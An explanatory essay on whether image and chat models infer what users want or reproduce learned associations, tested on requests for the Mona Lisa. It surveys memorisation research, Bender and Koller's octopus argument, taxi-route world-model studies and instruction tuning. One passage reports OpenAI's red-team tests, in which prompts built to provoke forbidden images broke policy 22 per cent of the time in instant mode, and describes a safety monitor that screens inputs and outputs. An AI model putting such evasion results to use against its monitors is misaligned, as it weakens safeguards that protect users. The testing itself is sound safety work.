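# Whether generative models anticipate what a user wants or reproduce learned associations, tested on the Mona Lisa

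## A request for the Mona Lisa and what happens to it

Generative models are computer programs that produce text or pictures after training on very large collections of existing text and pictures. Chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini let anyone get an image by typing a short request. If the request names a famous work of art, the image may look very much like the work itself. Some people think this happens because the system estimates what the person wants, while others think training linked the name to the picture, so that the name produces the picture whatever the person wanted. It matters how far each explanation is right, because they predict different results when the same system is given a less familiar request.

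Leonardo da Vinci's Mona Lisa is a common test case. *On Memorization*, a May 2026 blog post from Authors Alliance, an American non-profit that works on copyright on behalf of authors, used it as the example. The post's author gave ChatGPT and Gemini the prompt "generate an image of da Vinci's Mona Lisa", then gave Gemini a second prompt, "just the painting please". The post shows one picture from each service, along with a copy of the painting from Wikipedia. It does not describe what Gemini returned after the first prompt, so readers cannot tell what the author was trying to correct. This omission is unfortunate because only the second prompt told a system something about the author's wishes that the painting's name did not already convey.

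The author presumed, "without information to the contrary", that both pictures came from memorisation. They also presumed that the companies had permitted it, and perhaps encouraged it in training, because the painting is in the public domain. This is reasonable enough for a post about fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, because the author wanted an uncontroversial illustration. But they did not measure how close the pictures were to the original or test a rival explanation.

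The Mona Lisa example isn't tied to any one source. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) describes a quite different use of it, in which the startup TryAI had four language models draw the painting with a limited set of tools and then revise their drawings.

### From the request to the picture

Authors Alliance names the two services but not the models behind them. The likely candidate for Gemini is the image model nicknamed Nano Banana 2. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that it had become the default throughout the Gemini app, although paying subscribers could still regenerate a picture with its predecessor. For ChatGPT, the likely candidate is ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April. Neither identification is certain, so the following account describes how such systems work in general.

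The request first goes to a chat model, which is a large language model, a program that continues written text. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), an essay for lawyers, explains how one runs. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any sequence of tokens, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "once upon a", for example, a model whose training data included fairy tales will probably rank "time" highest. In symbols, the model is a function $f_\theta: V^j \to P(V)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary, $j$ is the number of tokens so far, $P(V)$ is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary, and $\theta$ is the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A separate sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats.

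The first stage of training repeats that prediction exercise over an enormous amount of real text. Each time, the training program adjusts the parameters to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Predictions can improve because the model has information about what the writer wants or because it has stored a copy of the same sentence, and training reinforces both in the same way.

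Developers then post-train the model on examples of good responses to instructions and on people's ratings of its answers. Cooper and Grimmelmann call this stage alignment and credit it with making ChatGPT behave like a conversational chatbot. People's wishes enter the training directly at this stage, since a rater will mark an answer up for being what a user would have wanted. But raters judge only the answer, so the same answer gets the same rating whether the model estimated the user's wishes or followed a fixed habit of response. Post-training therefore gives a reason to expect systems that satisfy people, but it doesn't show how they do it.

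The chat model may change the request before passing it on. According to OpenAI's guide for software developers, the chat model decides when to call the image generator and automatically revises the user's prompt. In the guide's example, the user asks for a cat hugging "an otter with an orange scarf", and the revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds a "warm, heartwarming style" that the user never mentioned. OpenAI's *Image generation* also describes a second route, which sends a developer's prompt directly to the generator. Sending the same prompt by both routes and comparing the pictures could show what the chat model contributes. The Authors Alliance demonstration used the consumer services, and its post doesn't include a rewritten prompt.

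Some image generators can also search the web. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that adds reasoning and live web search to image generation. The Decoder reported that OpenAI limited this mode's extended outputs to paying customers. The heise online article *Nano Banana 2 brings Pro features for free users* describes a Google model with access to current information and images from web search. Such access weakens the presumption of memorisation. By May 2026, either service might have retrieved the painting, or facts about it, before generating an image, and an image made with the original as a reference shows little about what the model had stored. The post does not state which modes its author used.

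The image generator may be a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text. Developers train such a model by adding noise to captioned pictures and adjusting the model until it can predict the added noise from the noisy picture and the caption. Or the generator may produce image tokens, which are codes for small pieces of a picture, by predicting them one after another, much as a chat model predicts words. Another component then turns the tokens into pixels.

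OpenAI moved from the first kind towards the second in 2025. OpenAI (2025) described its older DALL·E as a diffusion model and the new generator in ChatGPT as autoregressive, meaning that each piece of output depends on the pieces before it. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), that generator was built deep into the chat model and could use all of its knowledge. Current products appear similar from outside, since OpenAI counts "image output tokens" in its developer interface and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, gives the size of an output image in tokens. However, token counts do not reveal the whole design. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, offered a best guess that the 2025 generator produced a rough image in patches, from top left to bottom right, which a diffusion model then finished.

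For the Mona Lisa, the training data matters more than the generator's design. Both kinds of generator learn from pictures paired with text, and the words "Mona Lisa" nearly always appear with the same picture.

In ChatGPT Images 2.0, classifiers also screen the request before generation, and a safety monitor then inspects the generator's inputs and the finished image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the successor model of September 2026, describes this monitor as "trained to reason about prompt intent and content policies". So at least one part of a current system is explicitly trained to reason about the user's intent, but it decides whether to block a picture and does not affect how the Mona Lisa looks.

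The way a system processes a request can still change the image considerably. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts written to provoke forbidden images. In instant mode, 22.0 per cent of the images broke its policies, against 6.7 per cent in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to training, saying that the thinking model turns such requests into safe ones, while instant mode tends to draw what the user requested. These figures do not directly apply to an ordinary request for a painting, but they show that the image depends on more than the words a user types.

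### What counts as memorisation

People use "memorised" loosely in this debate, and Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their essay largely to correct that. By their definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. *Reconstruction* means getting the copy out by any means, including means unrelated to ordinary use. *Regurgitation* means that the model generates the copy as an output, whatever the user intended. *Extraction* is regurgitation that a user intentionally causes.

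Two of these definitions, regurgitation and extraction, mention the user's intention, meaning the user's own aim of obtaining a copy. A court could establish that aim from emails without examining the model. If one person types a name hoping for a copy of a certain photograph, and another types the same name hoping for something new, the model may return the same photograph to both. The first person has extracted the photograph and the second has received a regurgitated copy, even though the computation may have been identical. The definitions don't require the model to have estimated what either person wanted.

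Cooper and Grimmelmann use two cases to show what does and does not count as memorisation. In the first, researchers gave Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz". It produced a slightly grainy and shifted version of a photograph from its training data whose caption contained her name. Many different portraits would have suited the prompt, so producing that particular one is strong evidence that the model had stored it. In the second, a user had ChatGPT draw the *Star Wars* villain Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. Vader is easily recognisable in the results, but the model had combined things it had learned separately. No image in the training data showed the scene, so on these definitions the pictures are not evidence of memorisation.

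On this account, memorisation is a property the model acquires in training, whereas regurgitation and extraction happen when somebody uses the model. A company may refuse certain prompts or block certain outputs, but the copy remains in the model even though users don't see it. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this with Google Books, which holds complete scans of its books but permanently excludes one page in ten from the short extracts it shows searchers.

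If the Authors Alliance pictures are near-exact copies of images in the training data, and the models produced them without a web search, then the author extracted them, because the author asked for a picture of the painting. Confirming the copying would require checking the pictures against the training data, which outsiders cannot do. OpenAI describes its data only in outline, as a mixture of public internet material, material from partners, and material from users and its own trainers. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that researchers studying commercial systems often have to work with substitutes for the real training set. This is less of a problem for the Mona Lisa, because a large collection of pictures from the internet almost certainly includes it.

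Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023) define memorisation differently in *Understanding (Un)Intended Memorization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They count a feature of an image as memorised if it recurs in at least a chosen percentage of the pictures that a model makes from the same prompt with different random starting points. They sort these features by what users would expect. The face of Elon Musk is "explicit intended" memorisation when the prompt names him. The water and minarets that appear in a "photo of Istanbul" are "implicit intended", because users anticipate them without asking. Features that are neither in the prompt nor related to it are "unintended". Under this scheme, the Mona Lisa is a clear case of memorisation that the user wants. But the expectations are those of whoever sorts the features, and a model can meet an expectation without having represented it. The minarets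 also need not be a copy of anything, so under Cooper and Grimmelmann's narrower definition they are not evidence of memorisation, and "learned association" better describes what produced them.

### Stating the two explanations so that they can fail

A learned association is a link that a model learns in training between words and the words or images that usually accompany them. Memorisation can be an extreme case, where the link leads to one particular picture. If learned association explains an output, then the output depends on what accompanied the prompt's words in training, and the user's purpose affects it only through the associations of the words used to express that purpose.

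Intent inference means using a request and its context to estimate what the person wants, and letting that estimate shape the output. Because this describes a process, an output that happens to please the person is not enough to show that a model inferred intent.

Suppose a teacher has spent a conversation planning a lesson on how visitors to the Louvre see the painting, behind glass and over other people's heads. She then types the same eight words that Authors Alliance used. A system that infers intent should show the glass and the crowd, or at least ask whether she wants them. If a system returns only the painting, and keeps doing so no matter how clear the context makes her purpose, then it is not inferring intent for that kind of request.

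If the model does draw the crowd, that does not fully settle the matter, because "glass" and "heads" were in the conversation and could have prompted it through their own associations. In a sharper test, the teacher says her pupils are tired of crowds and glass, which keeps the same words but reverses the wish. If glass and crowds appear anyway, the model has followed the words rather than the wish. Interconnects mentions a well-known failure of this type in earlier image systems, which drew elephants when users had asked for none. If the pictures follow the wish over many such cases, despite the associations of the words, the simple form of learned association given here does not explain them.

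Intent inference could also fail a test of the model's internals. Researchers might find something in a model that looks like an estimate of the user's wishes, alter it, and see no change in the output. That would mean the model doesn't use the estimate to produce its output.

### Why the plain request cannot decide the question

The Mona Lisa is a good test because almost anyone can judge the result by eye, and people have reproduced the painting so often that we can safely assume the training data contained it. Its name is distinctive, and the prompt in the demonstration adds the painter's name, which rules out the song and the film with the same title. Because the painting is in the public domain, companies have little reason to block a faithful copy, so the output is less likely to reflect a filter than it would be with a modern cartoon character.

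The same features make the plain request nearly useless for telling the two explanations apart. A system that estimated very well what the person wanted would return the painting, and so would a system that had only learned a strong link between the name and the picture. The strength of an observation as evidence for one hypothesis over another is the ratio of its probabilities under the two. If $m$ is the familiar picture, $A$ is learned association and $I$ is intent inference, then $P(m \mid A)$ and $P(m \mid I)$ are both close to 1. Their ratio is too, so seeing the picture should barely change anyone's beliefs about which explanation is right. Repeating the request does not help, since each repetition multiplies the odds by roughly 1 again. A system that searched the web before drawing would also produce the same picture.

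The painting may also be an unusual case. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on whether generated images can be traced to their training data. In one illustration, the researchers took a model trained on public-domain works by 744 artists and showed how an image would have changed if each artist in turn had been left out of the training data. They concluded that most images from models with large training sets cannot be traced this way. But a model trained without any Leonardo would surely produce a different image when asked for the Mona Lisa, which suggests that the painting is an exception to their finding and a poor guide to how generators handle most requests.

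## The view that models reproduce learned associations

Many critics of generative AI think that a model given the name "Mona Lisa" simply retrieves the picture, so we need not assume it worked out anything about the user. Two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, make the fullest argument for this view, though they discuss language rather than painting.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file. A *communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to achieve with an expression, and it concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. *Meaning* is a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is an intent that people can use $e$ to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting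 from $e$ to $i$.

The words alone seldom determine the speaker's intent $i$. A listener starts from their conventional meaning, then draws on the situation and on guesses about the speaker's state of mind. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener must work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat. This second step amounts to intent inference. Bender and Koller claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn to do this, because its training data contain expressions without the intents behind them.

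They illustrate the claim with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and good at statistics but has never seen the islands, and in time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O may get away with small talk, which only requires coherent text. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. O doesn't know what a coconut is, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well accept the reply, but only because A supplies its meaning. Finally, A is facing an angry bear with only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O fails to help because a useful answer requires connecting words to things.

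Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models do far better on unfamiliar questions. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher, gave the example of asking in what order to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and grass so that the marble balances on top. Language models answer correctly, although the question is presumably not in their training data. This counts against one of Bender and Koller's replies to critics, that more text would not help the octopus because people keep forming new intents, so it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. A model that answers new questions correctly must be doing something other than looking up stored pairs.

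*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a language model's output seems to come from something that understands partly because of how people read. When people talk, each of them models what the other believes and wants. Readers do the same with text by strangers and can't easily stop when the text comes from a machine, so they supply part of its coherence themselves. On this account, a language model produces text without communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of "the reader's state of mind", because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The paper calls such a system a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance) because it stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to their meaning.

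In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applied a similar contrast to pictures. His *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding* separates three questions: whether a system makes good images, whether it matches them to the words of the request, and whether it understands the world they show. He answered yes to the first and "mixed" to the second, and he doubted the third after generators failed to mark the parts of a bicycle by function. A reader's comment on a later post by Marcus quotes his summary that such systems "always tried to use statistics as a proxy for deeper understanding". A faithful Mona Lisa is a good image that matches the request, but it is not evidence of whether the system understands the world it shows.

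### Models as compressed copies

Another version of the view compares models to compressed files. Lossy compression, which the JPEG format uses for photographs, shrinks a file by discarding detail, so the restored version is close to the original but not identical. The writer Ted Chiang made the comparison in a 2023 essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. Alex Reisner also makes it in The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026), where he rejects the industry's description of AI as learning and writes that AI "stores information and accesses it".

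Reisner's evidence includes long passages of books that researchers extracted from chat models. For images, he relies partly on an anonymous researcher who prompted Stable Diffusion with captions from the web and got near-exact copies of several dozen training pictures. Most of the copies looked fuzzy, like heavily compressed photos. Reisner also quotes Emad Mostaque, who headed the company behind Stable Diffusion and said in 2022 that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could re-create any of them.

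Mostaque's own figures suggest that he was exaggerating. Two gigabytes is one part in 50,000, so an even share for a one-megabyte picture would be 20 bytes, enough to store the words "a woman half smiling" but not a portrait. A model of that size can hold detailed copies of only a small fraction of its training pictures. For the rest, it can keep little more than what many of them have in common. The Mona Lisa is an obvious candidate for a detailed copy because so many training pictures show it.

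Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that a language model's parameters hold statistical relationships learned from the training data, rather than storing text as an ordinary database does. When a model has memorised a work, those relationships are strong enough that it could often generate the work. This is consistent with treating memorisation as an extreme case of learned association.

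In *The Fallacy of Compression*, Sag calls the comparison to compression "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading". Princeton's blog post *I am, myself, a lossy compression* attributes both rough recall of the training data and success on new questions to lossy compression. If that is right, the comparison can mislead because calling a model compressed does not tell us which of these abilities produced a given output. A compact summary of many conversations could even include patterns in what people tend to want.

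### The argument, and what it says about the painting

These writers do not all make the same argument, but the case against intent inference can be put together from them like this:

1. Training shows a model which words and pictures occur together, but not what the people who produced them wanted.
2. From such data, a model can learn only associations. Where one pairing is common enough, these may amount to a near-exact copy of a particular item.
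3. Working out what someone wants takes knowledge of that person's situation and state of mind, which the associations do not supply.
4. So a model responds to the words of a request and not to an estimate of the person's wishes.
5. When the output suits the person, it is because those words usually accompany something suitable. The person then reads an intention into it.

According to this argument, the words "da Vinci's Mona Lisa" are enough to make a model produce Leonardo's picture, even if the user hoped for a parody. Explaining the result of the plain request requires only that a model can learn a strong link between a name and an image. Premise 3 and the word "only" in premise 2 matter for the further claim that a system never infers intent.

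Premise 1 is the weak point for current image services. Bender and Koller's thesis covers systems trained only to predict text, and they allow that a system might learn meaning if its training data also represented speakers' intents in some way. In one of their thought experiments, a model trains on English text and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It would be unfair to expect that model to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Image generators, however, train on captioned pictures, and the captions provide the connection. Post-training then adds people's judgements of which answers they prefer.

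A defender of this view can reply that a caption records what a picture shows, not what a person typing the same words may want, and that ratings may only teach models to respond in a fixed way. Both points are reasonable, but they replace the argument that intent cannot be learned in principle with a claim about how much captions and ratings convey about it. Settling that claim requires looking at what models do.

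### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide some of the best experimental support for the association view in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions for trips between the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the model learned to predict the next item. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes computed with altered street lengths, and one on random routes.

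The models produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time for pairs of places that were not in their training data. The model trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. Anyone testing it as a navigation tool would probably have concluded that it had learned the map.

The researchers then tested whether the models treated two different routes alike when they led to the same corner and had the same destination. A model with a coherent map should do so, because the same onward routes are possible in both cases. On this measure, where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and even the random-walk model scored only 0.50. The researchers also reconstructed the street map that the random-walk model's directions implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Random errors didn't explain this,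 because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a much better map.

The problem became apparent when the shortest-route model had to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with random legal ones, its share of valid trips fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent reduced it to 8 per cent. According to the Harvard Gazette, Vafa thinks AI memorises countless rules and applies them as best it can, which looks intentional most of the time.

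That reading now needs revising for one of the models. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model, which had produced the incoherent reconstruction, and found that it contained an accurate map. They could identify nearly every intersection from the network's internal activity. When they altered the internal signal for the taxi's position to indicate a different intersection, the next turn would reach the goal from there in 93 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent when they inserted the signal for a random intersection. The bad directions arose because the signals for different intersections overlap, and the model sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on long, unfamiliar trips.

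The models trained on shortest routes fared much worse in the same examination.

| Routes used in training | Valid trips, no detours | Same place treated alike (perfect = 1) | Valid trips, 10% random detours | Intersections reliably identified inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 96% | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

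The last column comes from Beckmann and colleagues, who counted an intersection if they could identify it at least 90 per cent of the time, and the other columns come from Vafa and colleagues. The shortest-route model did track the direction of its destination, and Vafa's team could usually read its current position too, so it wasn't just following a list of memorised trips. But it gave excellent directions with a very patchy map, which is good evidence that apt output can come from piecemeal rules.

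These were small models trained only on directions, which limits what they show about ChatGPT. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in general language models. GPT-4 solved all of their fully specified seating puzzles, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues alike when both left the same arrangements open. GPT-4 is now an old model, however. The taxi study also concerns how models represent the world rather than the user. Every request stated the destination, much as the words "Mona Lisa" name the picture, so the models did not have to infer what the user wanted.

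### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that learned associations explain many outputs. The evidence for it is very good, and the plain request for the Mona Lisa is an especially clear example. Cooper and Grimmelmann write that "not all learning is memorization", so the weak claim does not imply that the outputs are copies.

The strong version of this view is that models only reproduce learned associations. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* describes AI as a statistical model of data attached to a mechanism for producing more data like it, and calls it bizarre to ask whether a minimal language model, written in 200 lines of Python, could understand anything. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, a sentence that The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* quotes and attacks.

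The main reply is that a training objective does not determine how a network makes its predictions, because many different internal processes can score well on it. To predict a taxi's next turn, a network might store whole trips, follow rough rules of direction or track the taxi's position on a map. The random-walk model was trained only to predict the next item in a list and was never given a map, yet it developed an internal map and used it. The length of the code also matters little, because most of what a trained model does depends on its parameters, which are not in those 200 lines.

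Bender and Koller accept that a network's internal representations capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but deny that these amount to meaning, because nothing ties them to the world. By the same reasoning, the taxi network's map is a pattern among direction symbols, and only the researchers know that it corresponds to Manhattan. Bender and Koller may be right about understanding, but their argument does not help much with intent inference, which does not require understanding in their sense.

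Their point about new intents gives the defender a better answer. Manhattan's streets were the same in all 91 million random walks in the training set, so the network had one fixed structure to recover. People's wishes vary between people and change during a conversation, so success with a street map is weak evidence that a network could estimate them. This answer would fail if altering a chat model's internal estimate of a user's wishes changed its replies, as altering the taxi's position changed its turns.

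## The view that models infer what the user wants

Bender and Koller doubt that a model can learn about intentions from text that does not record them. Jacob Andreas (2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about such text in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He argues that what people write depends on what they believe and want, so a model will better predict how a document continues if it can work out what sort of person is writing it.

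Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, claims that the language models of the time, while predicting the next word, sometimes formed partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far, and of people the text mentions. Andreas also claims that these representations influenced what the models wrote, much as a speaker's intentions influence what the speaker says.

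Suppose a text begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so the usual facts about root vegetables do little to help a model continue the text. The model has to predict what else someone who believes this would say.

In the formal version of the argument, a writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$ with probability $p(I \mid B, D)$, and produces a text $U$ with probability $p(U \mid I)$. The training data contain only $U$. But the sentences of one document tend to be consistent because the same $B$, $D$ and $I$ produced them, so a model that represents something like these hidden causes can predict the rest of the document more accurately.

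### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with a single author and ten propositions, and trained a small neural network to predict them. He gave the network no information about the different kinds of author.

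The network generated articles in almost the same proportions. About 31 per cent fitted an author of the first kind, 33 per cent fitted the second, and 36 per cent could only have come from an author who believed everything. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it produced that author's propositions 89 per cent of the time.

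So a network can learn about authors from text alone and use what it has learned. But the encyclopedia had only three kinds of author, and their beliefs, like the streets of Manhattan in the taxi study, never changed. The result doesn't show that a network could track wishes that vary from person to person.

For larger models, Andreas relies on other people's experiments. In one, a single unit of a network tracked whether the writer of a product review liked the product. Another used TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because the most common answer to each on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of a model's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these two prompts gave any information about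 the test questions.

Andreas takes this as evidence that the model adjusts to the goals of the supposed author. A learned association would also explain it, since the word "Professor" probably appears more often near accurate statements than near conspiracy theories. He also says that these experiments reveal only "narrow slices" of beliefs and intentions, useful for particular tasks.

### Working out the task from examples

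A related argument comes from in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. The words "Marie Curie was" could be followed by "a physicist" or many other things. But when "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" come first, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability.

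Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed what the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits as the first Bayesian account of this ability. Bayesian inference means revising the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicts the evidence. In their account, every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, which holds its sentences together. To continue a document, a model has to work out the concept, and it can do the same with a prompt:

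$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The model's prediction is an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by that concept's probability given the prompt. With $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is proportional to $e^{nr}$. If the examples distinguish the concepts well enough, $r$ settles at a negative value as $n$ grows, so the wrong concept's weight shrinks towards zero and the model's predictions approach those of the right concept.

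Xie and colleagues proved this for an artificial setting in which simple random processes generate the documents. The result isn't obvious, because prompts don't look like training documents. A biography, for example, doesn't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on such synthetic documents and found that accuracy improved with more examples and longer ones. The ability depended on the documents having hidden concepts.

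If this idea applies to pictures, a user who asks for three famous paintings as pencil sketches and then types only "Mona Lisa" has given good evidence of wanting a fourth sketch. But the proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that the data already contain the concept. The concept is also a type of document or task, so inferring it helps the model predict what usually comes next in such a series, which may not be what this user wants.

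### From continuing a text to serving a request

A model trained only to predict text would not be helpful even if its estimate of the writer were perfect. When a user types a request, the user is the writer, so the model would use its estimate to continue writing as the user rather than to answer.

In a 2026 essay for The Argument, Kelsey Piper compares GPT-2 without post-training to a current chat model. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the instruction as more text to continue and made up a correspondence involving a Mrs Taylor. The chat model, given the same instruction, attempted the verse and named Rutherford B. Hayes. Piper concludes that "next-token predictor" describes the first step in building a chat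 model but not the finished product.

Her comparison mixes two differences, because GPT-2 is also far smaller and older than the model that wrote the verse. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, offer a cleaner one. They were working at OpenAI and wanted GPT-3 to act on users' intentions, both explicit ones, such as an instruction, and implicit ones, such as the wish not to be misled. Their method had three steps:

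1. Contractors wrote good responses to a sample of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer.
3. The language model then practised on about 31,000 prompts, and a training procedure adjusted it to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

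The first stage of training favours output that matches how the text really continued, while step 3 favours output that the contractors would probably have preferred. Human judges preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of the parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

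The contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that other people had written, so they had to work out from the words what a stranger wanted. The training therefore included human guesses about intention, which Bender and Koller's octopus never had. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method aligns the model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. If the contractors shared a mistaken idea of what customers wanted, the training would have rewarded answers that fit that idea.

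InstructGPT could also follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its post-training. This is some evidence that it had learned something more general than a list of approved responses. But GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting, so post-training may mainly have changed how readily the model used abilities it already had. Piper goes too far when she credits almost all intelligent behaviour in AI to post-training. On the other hand, some of the samples Andreas uses to illustrate his case came from a GPT-3 model that he attributes to Ouyang and colleagues, so they don't show what training on prediction alone achieves.

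A reader objected to Piper that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, because post-training only shifts the probabilities. The output is still a probability for each possible token, but after post-training those probabilities no longer estimate how a web page would continue.

### A job and a species

The writer Scott Alexander, who has also made a bet about the progress of image models, responds to this objection in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks it confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Alexander adds that, according to the theory of predictive coding, the brain also learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, so if learning by prediction ruled out real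 thought, it would rule it out for people too.

His main example is a task that really is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude represents quantities such as the position in the line with spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares the quantities by rotating the curves. Nobody designed this method. Claude learned it because training rewarded the correct predictions it produced.

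Astral Codex Ten is persuasive against the inference from "it predicts tokens" to "it cannot be working out what I want". The line-break example, like the random-walk taxi model, shows that predictive training can produce an elaborate internal procedure. But the taxi models trained on shortest routes had the same sort of prediction task and ended up with patchy maps. Alexander's argument gives no reason to expect one result over the other when a model has to estimate a user's wishes, which are much harder to track than the position in a line.

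### Asking why the speaker chose those words

So far "inferring what someone wants" has been rather vague. Psychologists have a more exact version, the Rational Speech Acts model, which develops the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners understand people by assuming they are trying to be helpful. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, introduced its basic form. A listener hears a word $w$ in a context $C$ and wants to know which object $r$ the speaker means:

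$$P(r \mid w, C) = \frac{P(w \mid r, C)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r' \in C} P(w \mid r', C)\,P(r')}$$

$P(r)$ is the prior, the probability that the speaker would refer to that object, before the listener hears the word. $P(w \mid r, C)$ is the probability that a speaker who meant $r$ would choose this word. The denominator adds up the product of these two probabilities for every object in view, so that the resulting probabilities sum to 1.

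Frank and Goodman assume that speakers prefer specific words. If $|w|$ is the number of objects a word fits, the speaker chooses each word that fits the intended object with probability proportional to $1/|w|$. Suppose there is a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". A speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object, and would say "blue" a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square has no word that fits only that object, and would say "blue" half the time. With equal priors, the listener should give the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4, although "blue" fits both equally well.

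People behave much as the model predicts. One group of participants bet on which word a speaker would use, and another, the listeners, bet on which object a speaker meant. A third group was told that the speaker had used an unknown word, and their bets supplied the model's priors. The model's predictions correlated with the listeners' bets at 0.99, or 0.87 after Frank and Goodman removed the easy cases where the prediction was 0 or 100 per cent. The priors alone correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19, so the listeners were not just betting on the most noticeable object.

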